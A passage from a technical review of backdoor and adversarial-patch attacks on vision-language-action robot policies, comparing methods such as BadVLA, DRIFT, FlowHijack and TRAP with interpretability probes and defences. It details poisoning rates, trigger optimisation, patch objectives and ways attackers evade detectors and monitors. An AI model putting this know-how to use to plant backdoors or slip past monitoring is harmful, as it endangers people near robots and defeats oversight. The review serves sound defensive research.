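Huang and colleagues ran a better-controlled physical test of a targeted backdoor. They trained π0.5 on 200 clean and 2 poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks, with a blue cup as the trigger. When the cup was present, a PiPER arm put it on a white plate, as the attacker intended, in 46 of 80 trials and failed the user's task in 72. Without the cup, the backdoored model completed the user's task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 of 80 for a model trained only on clean data.

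Targeted patches have succeeded at broadly similar rates on real robots, in 8 of 15 trials for TRACO and up to 19 of 50 for *TRAP*. The robots, models and tasks differ too much to rank the methods, but these results are not evidence that backdoors provide much better control in practice.

A robot can also fail the user's task without completing the attacker's. Huang and colleagues found this when they limited the earlier goal-oriented backdoor to 1% poisoned data. On one suite, OpenVLA-OFT failed the user's task in 94.2% of trials but completed the attacker's in only 35.6%. In a step-by-step test on another suite, the robot nearly always approached the trigger object, but many attempts failed between lifting and releasing it.

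### Do newer models resist only perturbations?

Li, Zhao and colleagues conclude that π0-FAST is the most robust to adversarial attacks of the three models they tested. But newer models may not resist such attacks in general, since DRIFT made π0 and π0.5 fail more than 99% of the tasks they could otherwise do.

The natural-looking patches of Han and colleagues contradict the specific finding about π0-FAST, because they made the model fail every trial when the attacker had its weights. DRIFT does not contradict that finding, since it did not target π0-FAST, which produces tokens. The older patches did poorly on the newer models because their objectives were suited to OpenVLA. An attacker still needs gradients from the particular model or many queries to it, since patches often transfer badly.

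Backdoors can weaken on newer models too. When Huang and colleagues ran BadVLA in their own set-up, with 1% of the data poisoned, the failure rate with the trigger was 91.2% on OpenVLA, 75.9% on OpenVLA-OFT, 72.4% on π0 and 66.7% on π0.5. They used BadVLA as a baseline for their own attack and may not have tuned it well. Even so, BadVLA's near-perfect scores in *AttackVLA* do not guarantee that an attacker with training access can defeat every model.

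### One denoising step or many

Patches and backdoors seem to need opposite strategies against flow matching. DRIFT, a patch attack, works best when the attacker optimises the patch against the first of ten denoising steps, although a window of three or five steps works as well once the attacker corrects for conflicting gradients. FlowHijack, a backdoor attack, needs a much wider window. An and colleagues tested this on the Goal suite by training the backdoor on only the first part of the path from noise to action and varying the length of that part.

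| Part of the path trained | Success without trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| First 10% | 95.4% | 23.9% |
| First 20% | 95.3% | 57.4% |
| First 40% | 97.8% | 100% |
| First 60% | 97.5% | 100% |
| First 80% | 96.6% | 100% |

Tae and Lee attribute the contrast to what each attacker has to change. A patch only has to disturb velocities that the model already produces, while a backdoor requires training the weights to produce new velocities for images with the trigger. They argue that a narrow window provides too little gradient to learn these new velocities.

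This explanation is incomplete. An and colleagues drew their training times evenly from whichever window they chose and gave the backdoor loss the same weight, so a narrow window should have received just as many training examples. The way flow matching corrects errors may matter more. If an observation has only one correct action chunk A, a perfectly trained model at position x and time τ predicts the velocity

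v = (A − x) / (1 − τ)

This velocity always points from the current position to the correct action. The last of ten steps starts at τ = 0.9 and gives x + 0.1 × (A − x)/0.1 = A, so any earlier error disappears. In the earlier example, where one number should move from −0.5 to 0.5 and the first velocity is wrongly 0, each later velocity would be about 1.11 instead of 1, and the number would still reach 0.5.

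A backdoor trained on the first 10% of the path affects roughly one step, leaving the model nine steps to recover. Training on 40% covers about four steps and may teach the model a wrong direction that carries over to the remaining steps.

DRIFT's patch, by contrast, stays in the image at all ten steps, which probably contributes to its success. In a real model, an early error can also grow without the patch, and neither team has separated this effect from that of the patch's continued presence.

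### Are backdoors stealthier and more dangerous?

*BadVLA* describes backdoors as stealthier and more persistent than adversarial perturbations. There is good evidence for persistence. After Huang and colleagues trained a backdoored OpenVLA-OFT for another 5,000 steps on clean data, the robot still completed the attacker's task in 73.4% of trials, down from 86.4%. Some of that drop probably reflects a general loss of skill, because success without the trigger also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%.

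Patches are often more fragile than backdoors when the model's weights change. EDPA patches made on the base version of π0 had little effect after the model was fine-tuned on a new benchmark. This was a harder test of the patches than further training on familiar tasks would be. Removing a patch ends that attack, but the underlying weakness can remain, and someone with the weights can make another patch.

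Whether a backdoor is stealthier than an adversarial perturbation depends on when someone looks for it. Ordinary testing before deployment reveals neither threat, because a backdoored model works almost normally and a patch attack doesn't modify the model. During an attack, a backdoor trigger such as a mug or an upturned cup attracts less attention than an adversarial patch that looks like a square of bright noise. But Han and colleagues can disguise a patch as an ordinary picture, and an edited instruction may look like a typing error.

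The robot's movements can also reveal an attack. DRIFT makes the gripper close long before it reaches anything, which an observer could easily notice. An and colleagues trained FlowHijack to keep the robot's motion close to normal. In one task, a version without that training moved the hand at a peak speed about three times that of the clean model, while the full version followed the clean model's speed closely. The reported speeds of 6 metres per second and more are implausible for a tabletop arm, so only the relative difference is informative.

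A backdoor leaves more evidence after an attack than an adversarial patch does. Investigators can still inspect the altered weights and possibly the poisoned recordings, whereas a patch attacker can take the sticker away.

A poisoned model can reach every company that downloads it, but an adversarial patch can also work on every robot that runs the same weights. With either attack, someone usually has to put an object in front of each robot. The main exception is a backdoor whose trigger is already common in homes or workplaces.

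### Where the categories overlap

Some attacks use both methods. Before training their backdoor, Huang and colleagues optimise the trigger much as an attacker would design an adversarial object. One part of the objective draws the model's attention to the trigger and away from the object the user named, and another makes the model more likely to output the actions the attacker wants.

With the same training, OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's task in 20.4% of trials with the original trigger and 86.4% with the optimised one. This high success rate depended on both optimising the trigger object and changing the model's weights, because unmodified models never completed the attacker's task with a trigger present. The attack is still a backdoor by the definition used here.

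Ordinary objects can also make backdoors harder to distinguish from adversarial perturbations. *BadVLA* warns that everyday items could activate a backdoor without anyone intending it. The FlowHijack backdoor shows how this might happen, since it responded to an upturned cup but not to an upright one. It worked in more than 95% of trials when the upturned cup was between half and twice its training size, and moving the cup made little difference. An and colleagues did not test other upturned objects, such as bowls, but even an upturned cup could appear by chance in a kitchen.

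A model can also react badly to an ordinary object or phrase. OpenVLA almost always failed when a second robot arm was in view, and π0.5 rarely turned on the stove when the instruction called it a "hot plate". Nobody planted these weaknesses, but an attacker who found one could use it like a backdoor trigger.

The clearest way to tell a planted trigger from an accidental weakness is to show the same object to a model trained without the suspect data. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, unmodified versions of π0 and π0.5 failed in 9% and 6% of trials with the trigger present, so the object alone could not explain the much higher failure rates after poisoning. A robot's owner often has only the suspect model, so they cannot make this comparison.

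## Does the opacity of end-to-end policies raise the risk of hidden manipulation?

*BadVLA* states in its conclusion that end-to-end VLAs, unlike modular systems, "lack interpretability, increasing the risk of hidden backdoors". The idea is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Its experiments include no modular system and no attempt to find a backdoor without already knowing the trigger.

The claim that opacity raises the risk of hidden manipulation could mean that it makes a backdoor easier to plant, harder to find before the robot enters service, or harder to identify as the cause of a failure. The first idea has little support. The arguments for the other two are more convincing, although few experiments have tested them directly.

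### Planting a backdoor

An end-to-end model gives an attacker more of the system to corrupt. In a pipeline with a hand-written planner, poisoned data can corrupt only the learned parts. A corrupted object detector can report a cup in the wrong place, but it can't change the planner so that it drops the cup halfway. In a VLA, the same recordings train every step from the image to the gripper command, so an attacker can plant a new movement by changing a few action labels, as DropVLA showed.

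However, this advantage comes from learning the whole policy from data, not from opacity. If engineers could understand every weight in OpenVLA, the altered recordings would still plant the same backdoor, but the engineers would be more likely to find it.

*BadVLA* gives three reasons why backdoors designed for image or text models should be harder to plant in a VLA. Robot tasks can last hundreds of steps, which may dilute a small disturbance. Vision, language and action are so entangled that an attacker who controls one input can't easily control the robot's movement, and convincing poisoned demonstrations take effort to produce. Later attacks needed only a handful of altered recordings, so these obstacles offer little protection, but they also give little reason to think that end-to-end design helps the attacker.

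Modular robots can also carry backdoors if they use neural networks to recognise objects. *BadVLA* mentions earlier work that used physical patches as backdoor triggers on modular robots, but the two papers it cites, by Cheng and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, put adversarial patches in front of VLAs. Better evidence comes from research on ordinary image classifiers, such as BadNets, a backdoor attack that predates VLAs by several years and is the basis for one of *BadVLA*'s baselines. A robot that uses such a network to find objects has the same weakness, even if its planner is easy to read.

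### Finding a backdoor before use

Engineers can check what each stage of a modular pipeline passes to the next, read the planner's code, and verify the equations that relate joint angles to the hand's position. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that traditional robotics allows this inspection by construction, whereas the only principled way to study a VLA's failure has been to watch its behaviour. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*.

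These checks would expose malicious code in a planner more easily than a backdoor in a detector. A backdoored detector, like a backdoored VLA, would pass ordinary tests.

The pipeline is still easier to test because a detector's output has a right answer. A tester could paste thousands of candidate objects into photographs and check automatically whether the detector still locates the cup correctly. A VLA can reach a cup in many acceptable ways, so a slightly different movement may be harmless, and the tester often has to run the whole task to find out whether an object makes it fail. Searching a VLA for backdoors should therefore be slower, but nobody appears to have measured the difference by planting comparable backdoors in both kinds of system.

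### Working out why a robot failed

Suppose a robot puts a cup on the floor instead of the table. In a modular pipeline, the log might show that the detector's estimate of the table's position was off by half a metre, which suggests that the detector was at fault. A typical VLA leaves only its images, instruction and actions, and these may not be enough to tell whether the cause was a planted trigger, an adversarial patch or poor training.

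Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Occluding the Solution Space*, compared how the two kinds of system fail under the same attack. They placed up to five boxes, each 5 cm across, between a simulated Franka arm and its goal. The attacker knew the arm's geometry and the scene but could not query the controller.

To choose the positions, they sampled 15,000 arm configurations that avoided collisions and recorded which small cells of space the arm occupied in each. Every configuration q added a weight to its cells:

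w(q) = s_man(q) · s_clr(q)

Here s_man is high when the arm can move freely in many directions, and s_clr is high when it has plenty of clearance. Good paths tend to use the cells with the highest totals. The attacker then adds boxes one at a time, placing each where it covers the most remaining weight while keeping it at least 10 cm from the start and the goal.

The table shows success rates for three classical planners, as ranges over three scenes, and for two VLAs.

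| Boxes | Classical planners | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen position | 62–83% | 34.0% | 47.4% |
| 3, chosen positions | 22–65% | 0% | 14.2% |
| 5, chosen positions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, random positions | 73–99% | 43.2% | 52.2% |

A readable planner can therefore fail as completely as a VLA. But this is only limited evidence against the claim that opacity raises the risk of hidden manipulation, because the boxes physically block the arm and don't mislead the system controlling it. If the boxes leave no clear path, the planner should fail to reach the goal, although a score of zero doesn't prove that no path existed, since the planners had only one five-second attempt. The study also didn't plant a backdoor in either kind of system.

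Tang and colleagues report that when the planners failed, they typically returned an explicit failure within the time limit, and that on a physical Rokae arm the planner aborted safely. The VLAs slowed down near a box, drifted into contact with it, and then oscillated or got stuck. The team doesn't say how often each behaviour occurred. Even so, an operator who receives a "no path found" message knows where to start looking, although they can't tell from it whether someone put the boxes there on purpose. A VLA stuck against a box gives no such message, and its behaviour could have several other causes.

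### Reading a model's neurons as words

VLAs are only partly opaque. With mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations produce a network's behaviour, researchers can already find some of the concepts these models use and use those concepts to change how the robot moves.

Häon and colleagues studied the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum:

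FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

The vectors wᵢ, called value vectors, are fixed after training, while the weights fᵢ(x) depend on the input. Each value vector has the same format as the model's final output, so a researcher can convert it into a ranking of words. In PaliGemma, the vision-language model behind π0, the top words for one vector all concerned computer mice and keyboards.

Researchers sampled ten value vectors from every layer of PaliGemma and π0, and looked for vectors where at least four of the top 30 words shared a pattern. Such vectors were about as common in π0 as in PaliGemma, so learning to control a robot had not erased the older concepts. Tokens that stand for actions appeared in every layer, most often in the last. The models therefore don't seem to finish processing the task before they start computing a movement.

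To test whether the concepts affect behaviour, the team picked 10 or 20 vectors related to a word such as "fast" and fixed their weights fᵢ at a chosen value while the model ran. In simulated LIBERO-Long tasks, the "fast" vectors made OpenVLA's hand move 28% farther on average than the "slow" ones, though the size of the effect varied greatly between settings.

They then steered π0-FAST on a UR5 arm. Over ten trials for each setting, the "low" vectors produced the lowest paths when the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket. In a separate task, the "slow" vectors produced the smallest commanded movements, but the team only computed these steered actions at each step and had the arm execute the unsteered ones. The "high", "fast" and randomly chosen vectors made little difference.

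The work by Häon and colleagues is good evidence that some readable concepts influence the robot. It is less useful for finding a backdoor, because they began with a word and looked for matching vectors, and a trigger such as a patterned ball or a shifted joint angle may not correspond to any word. They also warn that a vector's meaning can change between models and tasks, and that one group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

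### Replacing a model's activations

Grant and colleagues intervened on a larger scale, with five VLAs, one policy that takes no language, and more than 420,000 trials. Their main method is activation injection. They record a model's internal activations H during task A, then run the model on task B and overwrite its activations at chosen layers ℓ and every time step t:

H_B(ℓ, t) ← H_A(ℓ, t)

If the robot then moves as it did in task A, the overwritten layers contain enough information to determine the movement. Excluding near-ties, the actions on π0.5 were closer to task A's than to task B's in 99.6% of cases. The robot completed task B in only 2.6% of episodes. The share of actions closer to task A's was 57.0% on NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% on SmolVLA. Injecting a random vector of the same size had no more effect than chance.

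The method also worked on a physical UR10e arm running π0.5. With injected activations, the robot switched to the other task in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never switched without injection. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm after recording, the robot reached for the old position in all 50 trials.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the models store movements as programs tied to fixed coordinates. Their injection results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the team overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action expert. Replacing activations so close to the output is much like replaying the recorded commands, which would also send the arm to the old position. Without injection, the physical robot went to the object's new position. *LIBERO-PRO* provides better evidence that these models depend on fixed positions, because π0.5's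 success fell to 38% or less when objects moved slightly.

The same study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to see what information they contain. In the late layers of every VLA, a probe identified the category of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated, with more than 99% accuracy. Yet the prompt often had little influence on the robot. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

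The 99% figure shows that information can be present in a model without controlling its behaviour. An auditor who found a clear internal response to a red mug would still need to test whether the mug changed the robot's actions. The figure doesn't show that the models understood the task, since a probe can recognise an empty prompt even if the model understands nothing.

### Splitting activations into features

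A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate them by rewriting the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set, ideally with one meaning each. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 SAEs, allowing 64 active features at a time, and identified 79 concepts involving motions, objects and positions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reproduce most of the variance in a policy's activations and still lose information the robot needs. When π0.5's activations were averaged over its 50 action tokens before the SAE was applied, the reconstruction retained more than 95% of the variance. Replacing the original activations with this reconstruction cut the average success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, because the average no longer distinguished approaching an object from gripping it. Processing each token separately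 worked much better on π0.5, but other models had different requirements. A backdoor could similarly depend on a small part of the activations that the SAE discards.

Concepts also tend to spread over several features. Removing one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model. So a defender might find and delete a feature that responds to a trigger without disabling the backdoor.

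An SAE left inside a working model can itself carry a backdoor. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered SAEs so that unmodified language models inserted unrequested code into the programs they wrote. The study did not test VLAs, but a company that downloads an SAE to monitor its robot would need to check where the SAE came from.

### Tracing the effect of an instruction

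Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined where language affects the action-generating layers of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They used activation patching, which differs from the injection method above in that it compares two versions of the same situation. The model processes one image with the correct instruction and again with a corrupted one. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run but restores the activation a from the correct run at a single layer ℓ:

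effect(ℓ) = M(corrupted run with a_ℓ restored) − M(corrupted run)

M is the error in the predicted flow-matching velocity, so a large drop in M means the layer carries information the model needs from the instruction.

Testing every layer this way is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the error:

effect(ℓ) ≈ (a_correct − a_corrupted) · ∇M

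The estimate assumes that the error changes linearly with the activation. It worked well for GR00T N1.7 but was unreliable for π0.5, so an auditor could not depend on it for every model.

Wulff and Cangelosi applied five kinds of corruption to 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO-10. GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 both reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, such as "left" in place of "right", but much less to abstract wording or an object that wasn't in the scene. The effect was concentrated in GR00T N1.7's early layers that attend to the vision-language model's output, while in π0.5 it was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. The researchers measured errors on recorded data without running the robots, so they could identify where an instruction affects an action but not whether the model interprets it correctly.

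A detector that looks only for large shifts in a policy's features could miss some backdoors. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction word such as "left" had some of the largest effects on the output but barely changed the overall geometry of the activations. BadVLA's trigger, by contrast, moved the features a long way. A backdoor that worked more like a direction word might change the robot's movement without such a large shift.

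### Does readable reasoning help?

Some VLAs produce an intermediate step before acting, which seems to give people a chance to check the plan that end-to-end models lack. *TRAP* (ICML 2026), which covers three such models, shows that an attacker can use this step too. InstructVLA writes a subtask in words, GraspVLA draws a box around the target and predicts a grasp, and MolmoAct draws its planned path.

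In the first experiment, each model received an instruction for one task and the reasoning for another. GraspVLA completed the reasoning's task in 94.2% of trials and never completed the instruction's. MolmoAct completed the reasoning's task in 12.9% of trials and the instruction's in 16.3%. A reasoning trace can therefore determine one model's movements but be only one of several influences on another's.

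The attack optimises a patch to change both the reasoning and the action. Without the terms that make the patch look natural, it minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(r\*ₜ | r\*₁ … r\*ₜ₋₁, õ, ℓ) + λ · L_action

where r\* is the reasoning the attacker wants, õ the image with the patch and ℓ the user's unchanged instruction. L_action measures how far the action is from the attacker's choice. A trial counts as a success only if the robot completes the attacker's task.

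| Attack, in simulation | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Action only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% |
| Reasoning and action (*TRAP*) | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% |

On MolmoAct and GraspVLA, changing the reasoning was enough to redirect the robot, and attacking the action alone mostly failed. On InstructVLA, the patch made the model write the attacker's subtask, but the robot's movements often became repetitive and achieved nothing. In those cases, a reader could not have predicted the robot's behavior from the reasoning trace.

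When uncovered, the printed patch altered GraspVLA's reasoning at least once in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 5. For the attack to succeed, the patch had to keep the reasoning wrong long enough for the robot to finish a grasp.

The same trace also helps defenders. The team built a small checker for each model that compares the reasoning with the user's instruction. For example, if the user asks for a carrot and GraspVLA draws its box around a knife, a separate object detector can flag the mismatch. The checkers rejected 87% to 93% of attacks but accepted only 77% to 87% of normal cases, which would mean frequent false alarms in daily use.

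An attacker who knows about the checker could also try to fool the separate detector, or could change the action while leaving the reasoning correct. Attacks on the action alone had weak results, which suggests the second approach is difficult on these models, but *TRAP* doesn't test a patch optimised for it. A backdoor might make it easier, because the attacker could train the model to write the correct subtask and then carry out the wrong movement. *TRAP* covers only patches, so it doesn't show whether a reasoning trace would expose a backdoor.

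### Explaining a known trigger and finding an unknown one

Someone who knows the trigger can compare the model's activations with and without it, or use activation patching to find the layers that respond. They may also be able to repair the model. *TMT* (2026) describes a method that runs a backdoored policy in matching scenes with and without the trigger, then trains a copy to act the same way in both. For three backdoors, success at the user's task with the trigger present rose from near zero to between 92% and 96%. The repair requires being able to put the trigger in the scene.

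An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to search much more widely, because the trigger could be any object at any size or position, a phrase, a joint angle, or a combination of these. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) presents VLA backdoors that respond only to certain combinations. These backdoors reduced one anomaly detector's success rate from 96–98% to 1–18%.

Trigger inversion, the usual way to look for backdoors in image classifiers, searches for an input change that reliably produces the same wrong answer. A backdoored robot may have no single wrong answer to look for. The goal-oriented backdoor, for example, makes the robot approach, grasp and release an object, all of which are normal actions in other tasks. Trigger inversion has begun to appear in VLA research. *When Attention Betrays* (2026), which tests a defence on OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, describes a general version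 called UNICORN. But no VLA study has clearly shown that an auditor can recover an unknown trigger before the robot is used.

The closest test comes from TMT's detector, which checks for signs that a backdoor has activated while the robot is running. It learns from runs without the trigger and needs no clean copy of the model. One part learns what the input tokens normally look like. Another predicts how each layer normally changes them and raises an alarm when the prediction is badly wrong. The researchers trained it on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the other seven, using backdoored versions of OpenVLA-OFT.

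| Backdoor | Triggered runs detected | False alarms on normal runs | Average delay, in model queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Goal-oriented | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.3 |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.7 |

In tests on two unfamiliar tasks with a physical WidowX AI arm, the detector also caught every run with a goal-oriented backdoor and raised no false alarms. These are strong results for a detector that isn't given the trigger. Detection can still depend on the type of backdoor. In the same simulated comparison, *TrustVLA* (2026), a competing detector, caught every BadVLA run but only 0.4% of DropVLA runs.

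TMT also depends on an earlier attack, because it chooses which layer to monitor using a run on a familiar task that has already been flagged and confirmed as a backdoor incident. Without the component that monitors this layer, detection of DropVLA on unfamiliar tasks fell from 73.6% to 15.2%. TMT can detect a backdoor only once the trigger appears, so it can't establish that a model is free of backdoors before deployment. DropVLA can open the gripper within a fraction of a second, so an alarm nearly six queries later may come after the object has fallen.

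Research on language models gives more reason to think that inspecting a model before use could reveal a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a suspect model's weights with those of a trusted reference and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how suspicious it looks. The vocabulary had 49,152 tokens in most of the experiments, and the top-ranked token was often part of the trigger phrase. But an attacker who knew the method could hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor.

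An auditor may also be able to detect hidden edits without a reference. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 inspected 114 language models with hidden edits and 103 clean ones, with no hints about the trigger. Both could identify edited models, and GPT-6 Astra caught more of them. However, it declined to give a verdict on nearly every clean model, so it could rarely confirm that a model was unedited.

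*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues more generally that opacity does not make backdoors impossible to discover. A model has to learn its trigger rule from poisoned examples, so a defender with similar examples should be able to learn it too. In the paper's experiments, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker, and every effective backdoor could be recovered.

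These findings may not carry over easily to robots. A language model's trigger phrase is made of tokens from a fixed list, which an auditor can rank one by one, but no such list exists for the mugs, textures and arm positions that could trigger a robot's backdoor. The defender in the learning argument also needs examples labelled by whether they activate the backdoor. For a VLA, getting one label may require running a task to the end, and the tester must first think to show the robot the object that acts as the trigger.

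## Which defences work, and against what?

Developers can defend a VLA by retraining it, filtering its images and instructions, monitoring its internal activations, or restricting the commands that reach the arm. In simulation, several of these defences restore most of the performance lost to an attack. But each one works against only some attacks, and a defence that stops one kind of patch can fail completely against another.

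Many tests also favour the defender because they reuse a patch optimised against the undefended model. They therefore measure protection from an attacker who doesn't know that the model has changed. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and includes it in the optimisation. When Tae and Lee adapted DRIFT to JPEG compression, the patch regained part of its effect. An adaptive backdoor attacker has to act earlier, by training the model so that the trigger escapes a monitor the victim may install later.

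### Retraining the vision encoder

Xu, Koh and colleagues published a defence alongside EDPA, their attack on vision encoders. The defence, adversarial fine-tuning, continues the encoder's training on images that contain patches. It minimises

½ ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ ‖E(v ⊕ δ) − E₀(v)‖²

where E is the encoder in training, E₀ a frozen copy of the original, v an ordinary image and v ⊕ δ the same image with a patch. The first term keeps the features of ordinary images as they were. The second pulls the features of a patched image back to those of the clean one. The rest of the model needs no retraining, because the encoder still produces the kind of features it expects. The patch keeps improving during training and restarts from random pixels every 1,000 steps, so the encoder meets many different patches.

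The table shows OpenVLA's average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites.

| Patch in view | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |

After fine-tuning, a random patch did almost no harm, but the optimised patches still made most trials fail. The benefit also varied by suite. Under EDPA, the failure rate fell to 39.4% on Spatial but only to 91.2% on Long.

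*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* introduces SARF, which compares the encoder being trained with a copy of the original encoder that receives the clean image. One term penalises differences in how much attention the two models give each part of the image when choosing an action. Another preserves the relationships between the features of task-relevant objects.

The same team designed AGSD, a patch that draws the model's attention to itself. SARF reduced OpenVLA's average failure rate under AGSD from 100% to 28.6%. On the PiPER arm, it raised success under attack from 23% to 65%, close to the 72% measured with no attack.

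### Reusing a defence on new tasks

Adversarial fine-tuning takes tens of thousands of training steps, and a developer may have to repeat it for each new task. In November 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested a shortcut in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*. They subtracted an encoder's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards, which gives an update that contains only the effect of the defence. They added updates learned on the Spatial and Object suites to the encoders of models trained for the Goal and Long suites.

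Averaging two updates weakens them if they point in different directions. For example, the average of two equally long arrows at right angles is only 71% as long as either arrow. The Spatial and Object updates were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.09. The researchers therefore restored the average to the typical length r of the original updates:

Δ_new = r · Δ̄ / ‖Δ̄‖

where Δ̄ is the plain average. In this case, that meant multiplying the average by about 1.35.

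OpenVLA-OFT was tested with EDPA patches in both camera images, first with patches made for the undefended model and then with patches re-optimised against each defended model. Each success rate comes from 500 trials.

| Suite | Encoder | No patch | Existing patches | Re-optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Original | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal | Fine-tuned on Goal | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
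| Goal | Reused updates | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Long | Original | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Long | Fine-tuned on Long | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Long | Reused updates | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

The reused updates worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on the task itself. Testing against a fixed patch can make a defence look much more effective than it is. On Long, both defences seemed to restore most of the performance lost to a fixed patch, but success fell below 50% once the attacker re-optimised the patch against them.

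EDPA's fine-tuning can fail against a different patch attack, even one that wasn't designed to beat it. On OpenVLA's Goal suite, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 60.4% of trials under an EDPA patch but only 2.8% under an AGSD patch. With SARF, the rates were 74.6% and 73.0%, and clean success barely changed, from 79.2% to 79.0%. Reused updates had the same strengths and gaps as the defence they came from. All the patches were made for undefended models, so these results don't show how well SARF would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

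The team also tested reused updates on a PiPER arm running π0, with 100 trials for each of four tasks. Printed EDPA patches cut average success from 68.0% to 20.3%. The reused updates raised it to 45.8%, and fine-tuning on each task raised it to 48.5%. The researchers don't report how well the defended robot worked without a patch, but in simulation the reused updates lowered π0's clean success on Long from 81.0% to 75.8%.

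### Checking the image against the joint sensors

A patch can alter the features the encoder extracts from an image, but not the joint angles the robot measures. In November 2026, Wang, Xu and Li based a defence called visual-proprioceptive consistency on this difference.

The method first works out where the arm should appear in the image, using the measured joint angles, the manufacturer's 3D model of the arm and the camera's calibration. It then looks for the arm in the encoder's features by comparing each image position with typical robot features and typical background features. This gives a share πₖ of the robot-like evidence at each position k. The mismatch is

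D = √( Σₖ πₖ dₖ² )

where dₖ is the distance from position k to the nearest place where the arm should be. For instance, if 90% of the evidence lies on the real arm and 10% on a patch 100 pixels away, D is √(0.1 × 100²), or about 32 pixels. With all the evidence on the arm, D is zero.

If D exceeds a threshold, the method uses gradients to find the image regions that contribute most to the mismatch, excluding the area where the arm belongs. It then blocks the encoder's attention to those regions, a few at a time, until D falls below the threshold or the method reaches its blocking limit. The model needs no retraining.

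The table gives average success rates in LIBERO, from 100 trials per suite.

| Attack | OpenVLA, undefended | OpenVLA, defended | π0, undefended | π0, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| UADA | 0% | 64.3% | – | – |
| EDPA | 0.3% | 62.0% | 81.5% | 92.3% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 63.0% | 76.3% | 91.5% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2.0% | 62.3% | 21.3% | 89.3% |
| Second robot arm in view | 4.0% | 60.3% | 45.3% | 83.0% |

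The defence restored most of the performance lost to each attack and barely changed average clean performance. On the physical WidowX AI arm, the defence detected the UPA patch in all 20 attacked trials. The robot put the duck in the bowl in 16 of them, compared with 5 of 20 without the defence and 19 of 20 without the patch.

Joint sensors improve the detection of ordinary patches only slightly. On OpenVLA, a detector called Deep kNN, which only checks whether image features look unusual, gave an attacked image a higher score than a clean one 94% to 99% of the time. The consistency check did so at least 99% of the time. The sensors helped much more against a natural-looking second arm, where Deep kNN managed 78%, the consistency check managed 97%, and the other vision-only detectors did little better than chance.

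Wang, Xu and Li also tested an adaptive attacker by adding D to UADA's objective to penalise a large mismatch. When D had little weight, the patch still disrupted the robot but the method detected it. When D had a large weight, the patch was harder to detect but did little more harm than random noise. The experiment covered only one attack on one model and one suite, so a different adaptive attack might do better.

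The method also depends on accurate joint readings and a calibrated camera. The researchers acknowledge that it may miss an attack that makes the model misjudge an object while leaving its view of the arm intact. They did not test a patch on the gripper, like DRIFT's, which might also be a problem because it would lie in the area where the robot should appear, and the method does not block that area.

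### Generic filters against a backdoor

Some input defences come from research on image classifiers and chatbots. The researchers who built BackdoorVLA, an attack on OpenVLA that uses a popcorn container and the word "\*magic\*" as triggers, tested several of these defences against it. Without a defence, the robot carried out the attacker's sequence of actions in 75.4% of triggered trials and completed 87.6% of its ordinary tasks.

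Random smoothing adds noise to the image, and SmoothLLM makes random changes to the instruction. Each left the attack success rate at 75.6%, and using both left it at 77.5%. These methods work best when an attack depends on exact pixels or characters, but an object such as a popcorn container is still recognisable in a noisy image. BadVLA's triggers also worked despite noise and JPEG compression.

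A separate language model that judged whether each instruction contained a trigger lowered the attack success rate to 54.7%. It made no difference on LIBERO-10, where the attack succeeded in only 19.2% of trials without it. The main results don't include ordinary task success under these filters, so they don't show how many harmless instructions the judge rejected.

Safe prompting, which puts a protective sentence before the instruction, reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but the robot also failed every ordinary task. OpenVLA is very sensitive to wording it hasn't seen in training, so the extra sentence may have stopped the model from doing anything useful.

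### Looking for a trigger's footprint

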